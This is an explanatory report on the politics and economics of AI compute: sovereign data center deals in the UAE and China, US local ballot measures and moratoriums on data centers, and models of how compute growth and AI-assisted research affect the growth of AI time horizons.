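The United Arab Emirates had to negotiate with Washington because US law requires a license to export the best AI chips to the UAE. In May 2025 the two governments announced a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi. G42, an AI company controlled by the UAE's national security adviser, would build the campus and operate it with US companies. The computing power would be reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers, with checks on who their customers were, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the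 unveiling of Phase 1* (2025).

In return for the technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centers, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Reuters reported in 2025 that a preliminary agreement allowed 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for US companies. On those terms, US companies would own most of the chips in a project that the UAE presents as its own.

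The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion, 1 GW project involving OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia and SoftBank. As of September 2026, its first 200 MW were due to come online by the end of the year.

War has since changed the plans for the rest. In March 2026 Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. People familiar with the project told Reuters that the later phases would probably be spread across the country, with air defenses and some underground buildings. G42 said work was progressing as planned. The cost of the changes is unclear, but several protected sites will almost certainly be more expensive than one large desert campus.

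### How China chooses the sites

China's government has gone furthest in deciding where data centers should go. In 2022 it launched the "Eastern Data, Western Computing" program, which named eight regions as national computing hubs. Four of them (Inner Mongolia, Gansu, Ningxia and Guizhou) have cheap land and electricity but are far from the east coast cities where most users live. Local governments, state telecom companies and private cloud companies pay for the data centers. The companies generally own the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

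China's National Data Administration reported that the hubs had about 1.95 million server racks by June 2024, 63% of them in use. It said direct investment of 43.5 billion yuan (about $6 billion) had drawn in more than 200 billion yuan in total. Newer AI sites did much worse. *MIT Technology Review*, citing Chinese media, reported in March 2025 that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was idle. That figure is less reliable than the official one and measures something different, but the reported reasons are plausible: local officials had rushed to build, some builders knew little about AI, and distant sites were poorly suited to answering users' requests quickly.

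China has also used public money to favor its own chips. Some local governments offered to cut electricity bills by up to half for data centers that used Chinese chips, the *Financial Times* reported in November 2025. The subsidy partly made up for the extra electricity these chips needed to do the same work as Nvidia's. Reuters reported the same month that the central government had told new state-funded data centers to use only domestic AI chips.

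### What "sovereign" compute secures

Governments often call compute "sovereign" when it is inside their borders. In *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, Cruzes (2026), an engineer at the network equipment company Ciena, distinguishes legal sovereignty, such as ownership and jurisdiction, from operational sovereignty, the ability to run the system and decide what it does. Cruzes treats sovereignty as a matter of degree that depends on what a country controls and which dependencies it accepts.

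A country has some control over a data center on its territory even when the chips are foreign. Its courts have authority over the building, its regulators can inspect it, and in a shortage the government may be able to claim some of the capacity. Cruzes also points out that large training jobs are hard to move, so a country that wants to run them at home needs the infrastructure in place beforehand.

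How much a foreign government could take away depends on which part is foreign:

- A foreign operator could stop the service the same day. It may also have to obey its own country's laws. For example, a US law, the CLOUD Act, can require American companies to hand over data that they store abroad.
- Foreign software would keep working for a while without updates, but it would become harder to secure and to use with new models.
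- Foreign chips already in the building would keep running after an export ban. The host would fall behind gradually, as other countries installed better chips and its own wore out.

Who operates the data center therefore matters more for protection in a sudden dispute than who made the chips. The Associated Press reported that the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor lost access to his Microsoft email in 2025 after the US sanctioned him. Microsoft said it had not cut off the court itself.

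By this standard, the UAE has gained investment and influence but limited control. Humain is in a stronger position because it owns chips and sells the computing power itself, though it still needs US licenses to replace those chips. Europe's gigafactories could be more independent in daily operation if European companies run them. China controls the most layers but has to use less efficient chips.

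### What the public gets in return

The security argument for public support is strongest for computing that a government itself needs, such as for its military or intelligence agencies. It is much weaker for subsidizing large data centers in general, since a server handling customers' requests does little more for national security in Virginia than in Ohio.

Research access is another good reason, because universities can't compete with frontier developers for chips. Britain's Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer that opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to H100s. OpenAI had about 300 times as much compute at the end of that year. A public center of this size can't train a leading model, but it can support a lot of academic work, including tests of models that others have trained. Tax exemptions for private data centers don't give researchers access unless the government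 asks for it.

Governments seldom ask for much in return beyond investment and jobs. Virginia requires companies to invest at least $150 million, and usually to create 50 jobs, to qualify for its tax exemption. Good Jobs First complains that many states do not publish which companies benefit or how much they save, which makes it hard to tell whether the exemptions had any effect. The largest exemptions often go to hyperscalers that would have built somewhere anyway.

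Conditions on access are more common in the international deals. The EU will receive computing time in return for its funding, and the UAE agreed to restrict who can use its campus. Conditions on the safety of AI models are rare. The model evaluations in Biden's order were an exception, but the order lasted only six months. The EU's AI Act has safety rules for the most capable models, but they apply whether or not the developer uses a subsidized data center.

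Competition between governments helps explain this. A state that attached strict safety conditions to its tax exemption might lose the data center to a neighbor. The United States got much more from the UAE because it controlled chips that the UAE could not buy elsewhere. A government offering scarce land, power or export licenses can set conditions more easily than one offering a tax break that 30 others also offer.

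## What say do local residents, voters and courts have?

Every data center in the United States needs local government permission to use its land. States usually decide how much a site may pollute the air and often how much water it may take, and judges can overturn officials' unlawful decisions. A large project may need several approvals, and a single refusal can delay it.

### Where a project can be changed or stopped

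| Decision | Who usually makes it | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City council or county board | Refuse the site, or limit its height, noise and distance from homes |
| Water supply | Local utility or state agency | Limit how much the site uses, or require recycled water |
| Air permit | State or regional agency | Limit pollution from turbines and backup generators |
| Tax agreement | City, county or school board | Change what the project costs, though it seldom blocks it |
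| Moratorium | Council, legislature or governor | Stop new approvals for a set time |
| Ballot measure | Voters | Ban large sites, overturn a council's decision or give advice |
| Lawsuit | Judge | Cancel or pause an approval, or overturn a refusal |

Opponents of a data center have the most influence early on. In most states, a developer that has its permits and has started building can finish under the old rules, so a later ban affects only future projects. But residents often hear about a data center late because developers ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements.

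Residents who go to court usually challenge how officials made a decision. In August 2025 a Virginia judge voided the rezoning for Digital Gateway, a planned complex of up to 37 data centers in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper notice of the public hearing. The county can hold a new hearing after a ruling like this, so the project is not forbidden. But the delay can be expensive, as the developers of Project Jupiter found.

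Developers also sue local governments. In September 2025 the board of Saline Township, Michigan, refused to rezone farmland for what is now a Stargate site. Related Digital and the landowners sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a legitimate land use. The township, which has about 2,300 residents, settled within weeks, and construction began in June 2026.

### Clarksville, Arkansas

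Serverfarm is building a $6.6 billion data center in Clarksville, a town of roughly 9,000 people. Opposition began only after developers started clearing trees in early 2026, according to *Mixed opinions, limited information about $6.6 billion data center* (Platt, 2026). In July the city council authorized up to $55 billion of industrial development bonds for the project.

Under this arrangement, the city issues the bonds, takes legal ownership of the property and leases it to the company. The company's rent repays the bonds, so the city normally owes investors nothing if the project fails. Because the city owns the property, the company makes agreed payments instead of paying ordinary property tax. The $55 billion is a ceiling, set at more than eight times the project's stated cost, presumably to leave room for the tenants' chips and their replacements.

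Residents collected 425 signatures against each of the council's two ordinances, which forced a referendum. McCauley (2026) points out in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* that the vote concerned the financing and did not directly decide whether the data center would be built. Platt (2026) reports in *Voters approve financing for $6.6B data center project in Arkansas town* that voters approved the bonds on December 1.

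The result is weak evidence that Clarksville wanted a data center, because construction was already under way and a "no" vote would mainly have changed the project's terms. Other places in Arkansas acted before a developer had started work. Independence County, for example, passed a moratorium in August.

### The ballots of November 3, 2026

Voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers on November 3, including 21 in Ohio, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They chose to limit data centers in 40 of the 41.

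Montminy (2026), in *Data Centers on the Ballot*, sorts 50 measures from the whole year, including those 41, by what they do:

- 24 ban data centers or pause permits, typically for 180 days or a year.
- 10 are advisory and bind nobody.
- 9 concern a particular project's zoning, bonds or development agreement.
- 7 change the approval process, for example by requiring a public vote on large projects.

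Many of the bans apply only above 25 megawatts, enough to power about 18,000 H100 chips at 1,400 watts each, so they rule out any large AI campus. Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, reports that Conneaut, Defiance, Oregon and Sunbury in Ohio chose this limit, while Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned data centers outright.

The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a measure by 325 to 105. It would have required an independent review, a public hearing and written findings before the city approved a large development. It would not have affected the multibillion-dollar data center that Applied Digital already had approval to build there. The mayor, who opposed the measure, disputed that the vote was a simple referendum on data centers (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor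 of data centers*).

The 40-to-1 result probably overstates how united Americans are. Of 38 measures counted in September, residents had put 31 on the ballot by petition, so most of the votes took place where opponents were already organized.

Nobody appears to have published a total for the planned capacity these measures cover. Ballotpedia News gives figures for projects connected with two Wisconsin measures from different dates in 2026: a 3.5 GW campus for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, and a proposed 0.8 GW campus in Janesville. Adding these figures would not show how much capacity voters blocked. Janesville's measure, for example, requires the city to get voters' approval before allowing a project above $450 million on the site, and voters could still approve one.

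### Statewide pauses

In July 2026, New York became the first state to pause large data centers. Its legislature had passed a one-year moratorium for sites above 20 megawatts, but Governor Kathy Hochul ordered her own, which starts at 50 megawatts (Coen, 2026, *New York Enacting Nation's First Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). In Maine, Governor Janet Mills vetoed a moratorium that would have lasted until November 2027. MultiState reports that she considered a moratorium appropriate in principle but objected that the bill made no exception for a project at a former paper mill in the town of Jay.

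Texas stopped issuing permits for large new data centers without passing a law. In August, Governor Greg Abbott paused approvals to power up these facilities while the grid operator audited them, and on September 21 he told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing them air and stormwater permits. Some construction permits still got through an automated filing system, and the agency later suspended 17 approvals.

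Abbott lost reelection on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information. By November 16 the agency had resumed permitting, although the operator had not yet published its findings. *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* (Mesa, 2026) reports that one of the first permits went to a 750-megawatt gas plant for a SpaceX data center. Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has promised a new moratorium until legislators pass protections for residents, but new laws would generally not take effect until September 2027.

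### What the surveys asked

Gallup asked Americans from March 2 to 18, 2026, whether they favored or opposed "the construction of a data center in your area to support artificial intelligence". *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that 71% were opposed, including 48% who were strongly opposed. Only 53% opposed a local nuclear plant in the same survey.

Half of the opponents in a follow-up survey mentioned the use of resources such as water and energy. About a fifth mentioned quality of life, and a similar share mentioned economic costs such as higher bills. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs and 13% mentioned tax revenue.

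The Annenberg Public Policy Center found less opposition, 49%, in a survey that ended in March. Its *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* reports that this had risen to 61% by the next survey, in June and July. The gap between the Gallup and Annenberg figures for March suggests that the wording matters, perhaps because Gallup's question mentioned AI.

Pew Research Center surveyed 10,548 adults from July 20 to August 9 and found that 54% called data centers mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January (Kennedy 2026, *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative*). The share who thought data centers harmed nearby residents' quality of life rose from 30% to 49%.

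Greater awareness may account for about half of the rise in environmental concern. In January, Pew Research Center (2026) asked only people who had heard of data centers whether these were "mostly good or bad" for the environment, and 53% said mostly bad. The share of Americans who had heard nothing about data centers then fell from 25% to 12%. If Pew asked the question the same way both times, and 53% of those who had heard of data centers still held this view, the share among all Americans would have risen to about 47%. The rest of the increase, about seven points, would reflect changed opinions.

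### How good are the complaints and the promises?

US data centers directly used about 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. That is about 0.1% of what the country's public water systems supply, though the power plants supplying the data centers used roughly twelve times as much. Data centers can take a far larger share of a local supply. In The Dalles, Oregon, Google used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021, and the city went to court to keep a newspaper from getting the figures. Closed-loop cooling greatly reduces water use but often needs more electricity.

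**Air pollution.** A data center's air pollution depends largely on whether it generates its own power. Virginia's legislative research agency, JLARC, found that data centers' backup generators produced less than 4% of northern Virginia's nitrogen oxide emissions. Gas turbines that run all day are a more serious concern. In 2025 an environmental law group photographed 35 turbines at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which was operating without an air permit for them. The county later permitted 15. City tests found no dangerous pollution, but they did not measure ozone.

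JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit agency, found that data center noise is seldom loud enough to damage hearing but can disturb neighbors because it is constant. About a third of the state's data centers are near homes. Building farther from homes and using quieter cooling equipment can solve much of the problem, and both are easier to require before construction.

The complaint that data centers create few permanent jobs is largely correct, judging by Virginia, where a finished data center has about 50. A typical site there employs around 1,500 people at the peak of construction, but many may come from elsewhere, and the work usually lasts a year or two unless the company keeps expanding.

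**Tax revenue** is the strongest local argument for data centers, at least where a government taxes the equipment. In five Virginia localities with established data centers, the industry supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. The highest share was in Loudoun County, which has used the money to keep other property taxes down. But computer equipment loses taxable value quickly, so the revenue depends on owners continuing to replace their chips. A town that gives up most of the tax to attract a project gets much less revenue, however much the project costs.

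Water and noise are therefore good reasons to regulate a site closely, but they do not justify refusing every data center. A town with scarce water or a proposed gas plant next to homes has a much better case for refusing one.

### Can a community hold a developer to its promises?

A community benefit agreement is a contract in which a developer promises benefits such as local hiring, noise limits or money for parks. In return, community groups usually promise to support the project, or at least not to oppose it.

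Courts can enforce these agreements only if the promises are clear enough. A noise limit at the property line, with regular measurements and a fine for each violation, is much easier to enforce than a promise to "try to hire locally", which is almost worthless. Residents who did not sign generally cannot sue. The agreement also has to bind later owners and tenants, especially for data centers, where different companies often own the land, the building and the chips.

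Developers have not always kept their agreements on older construction projects. The 2005 agreement for Atlantic Yards, a large development in Brooklyn, required an independent monitor, but the developer never hired one. A 2001 agreement for a project next to the Staples Center arena in Los Angeles worked better because the city put many of the promises into its own contract with the developer and could enforce them itself.

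Saline Township's settlement has stronger legal backing than a private agreement because it is also a court judgment. The developer agreed to pay about $14 million for purposes such as fire services and farmland preservation, and to limit noise and water use. If the developer breaks those terms, the township can go back to the judge. But the payment is less than 0.1% of the project's reported $16 billion value, so the township may have settled for much less than the developer could have afforded.

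### Does a refusal reduce the total?

So far, local opposition seems mainly to have moved and delayed data centers. Tucson's city council unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data center project, in August 2025. The developer continued to pursue the same site under county rules, without the city's water, and switched to a cooling system that needed less water.

McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* says that more than 100 local governments had enacted bans or restrictions by August 2026, blocking or delaying an estimated $64 billion of projects. A 2025 report by Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, gave the same total, with $18 billion blocked and $46 billion delayed. If the law firm took its figure from that report, the figure predates the 2026 moratoriums and is probably much too low. But most of the $64 billion was delayed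 rather than blocked, and some of the blocked projects may have moved elsewhere.

New York's pause halted about $10 billion of development, according to Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026). That would pay for about 0.3 GW of capacity if it includes the chips, or around 1 GW if it covers only the buildings. Either amount is small for an industry planning tens of gigawatts. Developers can also try many other places. The United States had at least 1,500 data centers in development in February 2026, according to Hatfield (2026), *Key Facts About U.S. Data Centers*.

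Developers find it harder to move a data center project as more places refuse it, because the new site also needs power. A developer that loses a site with a grid connection could wait years for another, although it can put its chips in any building that is ready. Local opposition could reduce the total computing capacity built if it spread across the regions with spare power. A long pause in data center construction in Texas would matter far more than bans in dozens of small towns.

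### Can a town address the risks of AI itself?

Some opponents object to AI as well as to the data center. In Gallup's follow-up survey, worries about AI accounted for most of the opposition that did not concern resources, pollution, quality of life or costs. But an official deciding on an air permit has to apply the law's emissions standards. Zoning boards have more discretion, though a refusal based only on what a future model might do would be easy to challenge in court.

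Voters and councils have more freedom when they write general rules. Courts usually uphold a ban on large data centers if it has a reasonable connection to land use, water or noise, even if many supporters' real concern was AI. Such a ban can keep a data center out, but it does not make AI models safer, because the developer can train and run them somewhere else.

In return for a tax agreement, a town could also ask for safety commitments, such as naming the tenant and reporting serious incidents. It would need outside experts to judge whether an AI developer was keeping promises about its models, and the tenant might change several times during the agreement. Emergency plans for fires, fuel leaks and power failures are more realistic to ask for, since local fire departments already know how to inspect for those.

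## How much does more computing capacity speed up AI capability?

When a town refuses a data center, the developer usually builds it somewhere else. But if power shortages, nervous lenders and local opposition together reduced total computing capacity, AI would presumably improve more slowly. How much more slowly depends on how much progress comes from compute rather than better ideas, and on whether AI systems can come up with those ideas themselves.

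The usual measure of AI capability is the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives models tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. From 2019 to 2025 the best models' time horizon doubled about every seven months, according to METR (2026). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models.

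### What developers do with extra compute

A developer with more chips can train a larger model on more data. It can also do more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI finds that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy.

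More reinforcement learning has not always produced the leap people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) recalls seeing good arguments that it could bring an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. Models fell well short of that, although the time horizon's doubling time did shorten from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 days in 2025.

Extra chips also let researchers test more ideas, and at a larger scale, before committing to a full training run. These experiments have used most of OpenAI's compute. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company spent about $7 billion on compute in 2024, with $5 billion going to research, mostly experiments, and $2 billion to running models for customers.

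Compute remains useful after training because a model can reason for longer or try a problem several times. If a model succeeds in 30% of attempts and a program can recognize a correct answer, five independent attempts will find a solution 83% of the time, using five times as much compute. Without a reliable check, the extra attempts help much less because nobody knows which answer to keep.

Serving customers takes chips away from research, but the revenue pays for more chips. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that the combined revenue of frontier developers, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic drove most of the increase, growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Using revenue to buy more chips is the slowest way for compute to improve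 AI, because a large campus takes a year or two to build.

### A model of compute and time horizon

How much would a slowdown in compute delay AI? Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, start from two observations. Time horizon grew at a steady rate from 2019 to 2025, and so, roughly, did the compute that OpenAI used for research and training. They then make two main assumptions:

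- Time horizon (Y) depends on training compute (C) multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms (A), so Y = F(A × C). If a better algorithm gets the same result from half the compute, A doubles.
- Researchers improve algorithms by running experiments. The improvement per year, dA/dt, is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the compute used for experiments. A larger β means that new improvements get harder to find faster, and a larger λ means that extra experiments help more.

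The rest is a short derivation. Write g for a growth rate, measured logarithmically, so that halving it doubles the doubling time.

1. A × C grows at the combined rate of training compute and algorithms. If 1% more of it lengthens the time horizon by γ percent, then g_Y = γ × (g_C + g_A).
2. Dividing dA/dt by A shows that g_A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. When experiments grow steadily, this ratio settles at a constant value, which requires β × g_A = λ × g_E. Algorithms therefore improve at the rate g_A = (λ/β) × g_E.
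3. If developers keep dividing their research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, both grow at the rate of the total, g_R. Then g_Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g_R.
4. Since g_Y and g_R were both constant from 2019 to 2025, γ must have been constant too. If it stays constant, time horizon grows in proportion to compute, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizon.

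This claim is stronger than the familiar one that compute and capability have risen together. In the equations, algorithms improve only through experiments, which need compute, so a compute shortage slows both sources of progress. The equations also leave out researchers, whether human or artificial, and therefore rule out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems keep finding better algorithms and using them to build better AI systems without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is contestable.

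Whitfill and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory. If γ is constant, then among models with the same algorithms, each tenfold increase in training compute should multiply time horizon by the same factor. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 suit this test because the models within each family differ mainly in size and training compute. They inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, which gave them 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute.

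A single slope explained 91% of the variation within each combination of model family and benchmark, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute. The estimated exponent, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times the training compute gives about 2.8 times the time horizon if the algorithms stay the same.

The fit is good, but it is based on only two model families, and the gains tapered off slightly among the largest models. This evidence also addresses only the less controversial half of the theory, since comparing large and small Llama models cannot show whether experiments are the limiting factor in the search for better algorithms.

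Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on OpenAI's own projections of its compute spending, which The Information reported in September 2025. Under those projections, compute keeps growing at about its previous rate until around 2028 and then slows.

| Task length and success rate | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week, 50% | About 2 years |
| One month, 50% | About 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
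| One month, 80% | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after compute growth slows. If the gains taper off, the delay for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

The seven-year result is useful mainly as an illustration of how much compute could matter, because it extends a trend that has since changed. METR reported a one-hour horizon in March 2025. If that horizon had doubled every seven months, it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026, about a quarter of what METR measured.

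### From 27 hours to a month of work

The same reasoning applies to the newer figures. A working month is about 167 hours, 6.2 times the current 27, so reaching it takes about 2.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes 9.5 months, which puts the date around September 2027. If compute growth halves and the proportionality holds, each doubling takes 7.2 months and the total is about 19 months, which moves the date to mid-2028.

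The growth rate of AI time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for errors in the estimates of how long people take on each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the time horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

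| True horizon now | Doublings to 167 hours | At the current pace | If compute growth halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 3.8 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 27 hours | 2.6 | 9.5 months | 19 months |
| 62 hours | 1.4 | 5 months | 10 months |

At the current pace, even a large measurement error therefore moves the date by only four or five months, about half the delay that halving compute growth would cause.

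Some past growth in time horizons may also have been unusually easy. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If so, Whitfill and colleagues may overestimate how much each further increase in compute will lengthen time horizons.

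A 167-hour horizon would not mean that AI could replace an employee for a month. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are much "cleaner" than real work, and that AI agents do considerably worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests score it.

### Why progress sped up in 2026

A time horizon that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold a year, and one that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold. Until 2025, OpenAI's research compute and time horizon grew at almost the same rate. If they still grew together, research compute would now have to be growing about tenfold a year too. There is no sign of this in the capacity data. OpenAI's power capacity roughly tripled in 2025, and with more efficient chips its computing capacity would have grown a little over fourfold.

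Some of the faster progress may be temporary. Reinforcement learning started with a small share of training compute, so developers could increase it much faster than their total capacity. Once it takes up a large share, it can grow only as fast as total capacity, and progress should slow toward the rate that this growth allows.

The other main candidate is AI doing AI research. The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data on models, compute and staffing, and interviewed roughly 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain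 the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of it to help from AI.

The doubling is uncertain. METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how it analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central judgment. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment from AI companies for this work, though they do give it access to their models.

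Still, the result surprised some well-informed people. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Anthropic's safety policy depends partly on how much of the speed-up in progress comes from AI rather than compute. It sets a threshold that is met when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automated research, not extra compute, plausibly explains the increase. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks Anthropic already has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment.

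In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR's 80% overstates AI's contribution. Faster researchers need more chips to test their ideas, so a company whose staff become more productive will also buy more research compute. Tadepalli uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so doubling both labor and compute doubles progress, while doubling labor alone raises it by 46%. After accounting for the extra research compute, Tadepalli estimates that AI's share of the acceleration is below half.

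This objection seems right but incomplete. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but experiments use most of a developer's research compute. AI assistance may have made the extra experiments worth paying for, so the dispute is partly about whether to attribute their effect to compute or to AI assistance.

In an appendix that considers labor, Whitfill and colleagues use estimates for OpenAI, where staff grew 1.6-fold a year, and find that halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. AI assistance could reduce the effect much further because it can expand faster than a human workforce. If compute were growing fourfold a year and effective research labor, including AI, were growing tenfold, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 28% under the same estimates.

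By the same estimates, progress could hold a steady pace without new chips only if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency roughly tripled the useful research labor. The estimates imply that doubling research labor eventually makes algorithms about 1.55 times as efficient. If doubling efficiency only lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each round of improvement is therefore smaller than the last and growth slows. Useful labor could triple if AI researchers became better as well as more numerous, but the estimates are too rough to determine whether that will happen.

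AI's weakness at judgment is one reason for doubt. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction takes similar judgment. An AI system that can write any experiment but can't tell which ones are worth running would use a lot of compute.

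Data from inside the companies also suggest that AI does worse at real research than benchmarks indicate. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026 with figures from OpenAI and Google, all at an 80% success rate. The extrapolation is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the companies' figures at about 12 and 9 minutes.

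Naam's ratios overstate the gap with METR's measurements because METR's 27-hour time horizon is for a 50% success rate. In METR's early results, horizons at an 80% success rate were about a fifth as long. But a fifth of 27 hours is still more than five hours, so a wide gap remains.

In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, Google attributed the model's above-trend score to more compute and organizational investment. Google reported no significant speedup in Google DeepMind's progress, although AI was writing most of the company's production code. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and humans still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

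However, the lab's head, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* in an interview published on November 29 that AI helping to build its successors was a major factor in the quality of the Gemini 4 models and the pace of their release. Google released four of them in about five weeks (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

Both accounts could be true. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a lab needs more and more research effort just to maintain its pace, so AI could be doing a lot of useful work without any visible acceleration. A lab can also release several versions of a model quickly without quickly improving its best one. October's measurements are better evidence of the pace of progress than an executive's general description.

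The evidence on algorithms also leaves it unclear how much compute contributes. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better algorithms multiply the value of training compute by a factor of about 3.5 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 2 to 37. At the central estimate, algorithms contribute nearly as much as larger training runs do. But developers found those algorithms by running experiments, which use compute, so part of the gain from algorithms also comes from compute.

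A reasonable guess is that halving the growth of compute would slow the growth of time horizons by between a quarter and a half. The upper figure is the Whitfill result without labor, and the lower one assumes that AI already supplies a lot of research labor that can partly substitute for experiments. If experiments are a strict bottleneck, the figure is closer to a half even with very capable AI researchers.

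### Will compute keep growing this fast?

Epoch AI argued in 2025 that the growth of compute would probably slow because larger projects take longer. Investors are unlikely to pay for a thousandfold expansion all at once. They would rather pay for a smaller one, see what the resulting models earn, and then decide on the next. The wait between decisions gets longer as the projects grow:

| What limits the next expansion | Developer's investment in compute | Lead time |
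|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Epoch AI's best guess was that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to lead times. OpenAI then had over $15 billion of compute, and at its growth rate of about 2.2-fold a year, it would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Longer lead times would push that to around 2035. Adding one year per tenfold increase would explain only about two years of this delay, and the rest arises because Epoch AI lets delays accumulate from one expansion to the next.

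Lead times have lengthened, and for power they can exceed Epoch AI's figures, because a large gas turbine often takes five years or more to arrive. But companies have responded by ordering earlier. OpenAI's Ohio lease, which covers construction through 2032, was signed long before anyone could know what the first buildings will earn. Outside forecasters expected OpenAI's power capacity to grow about threefold again in 2026, so the slowdown does not yet appear in their forecasts. Companies can keep ordering early only as long as lenders will pay for several rounds of construction at once.

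Epoch AI's 2025 report on AI in 2030 was more optimistic. It projected that scaling would remain feasible through the decade, with training runs reaching about 10^29 operations, a thousand times the 10^26 used for a recent model. That increase would take a little over four years if training runs grew fivefold a year, and more than six if they grew threefold. The two analyses are compatible because Epoch's is about whether the power, chips, data and money could be available by 2030, while the other is about whether investors would commit to them that quickly.

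Diminishing returns could also limit scaling, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by an international panel of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Returns already diminish in one sense, since ten times the training compute gives less than three times the time horizon. Developers have kept up the pace of progress by multiplying their compute every year and improving their algorithms. Progress would slow more sharply if each tenfold increase in compute also began to give a smaller multiple than the last, and there are hints of this in results from the largest Llama and Qwen models.

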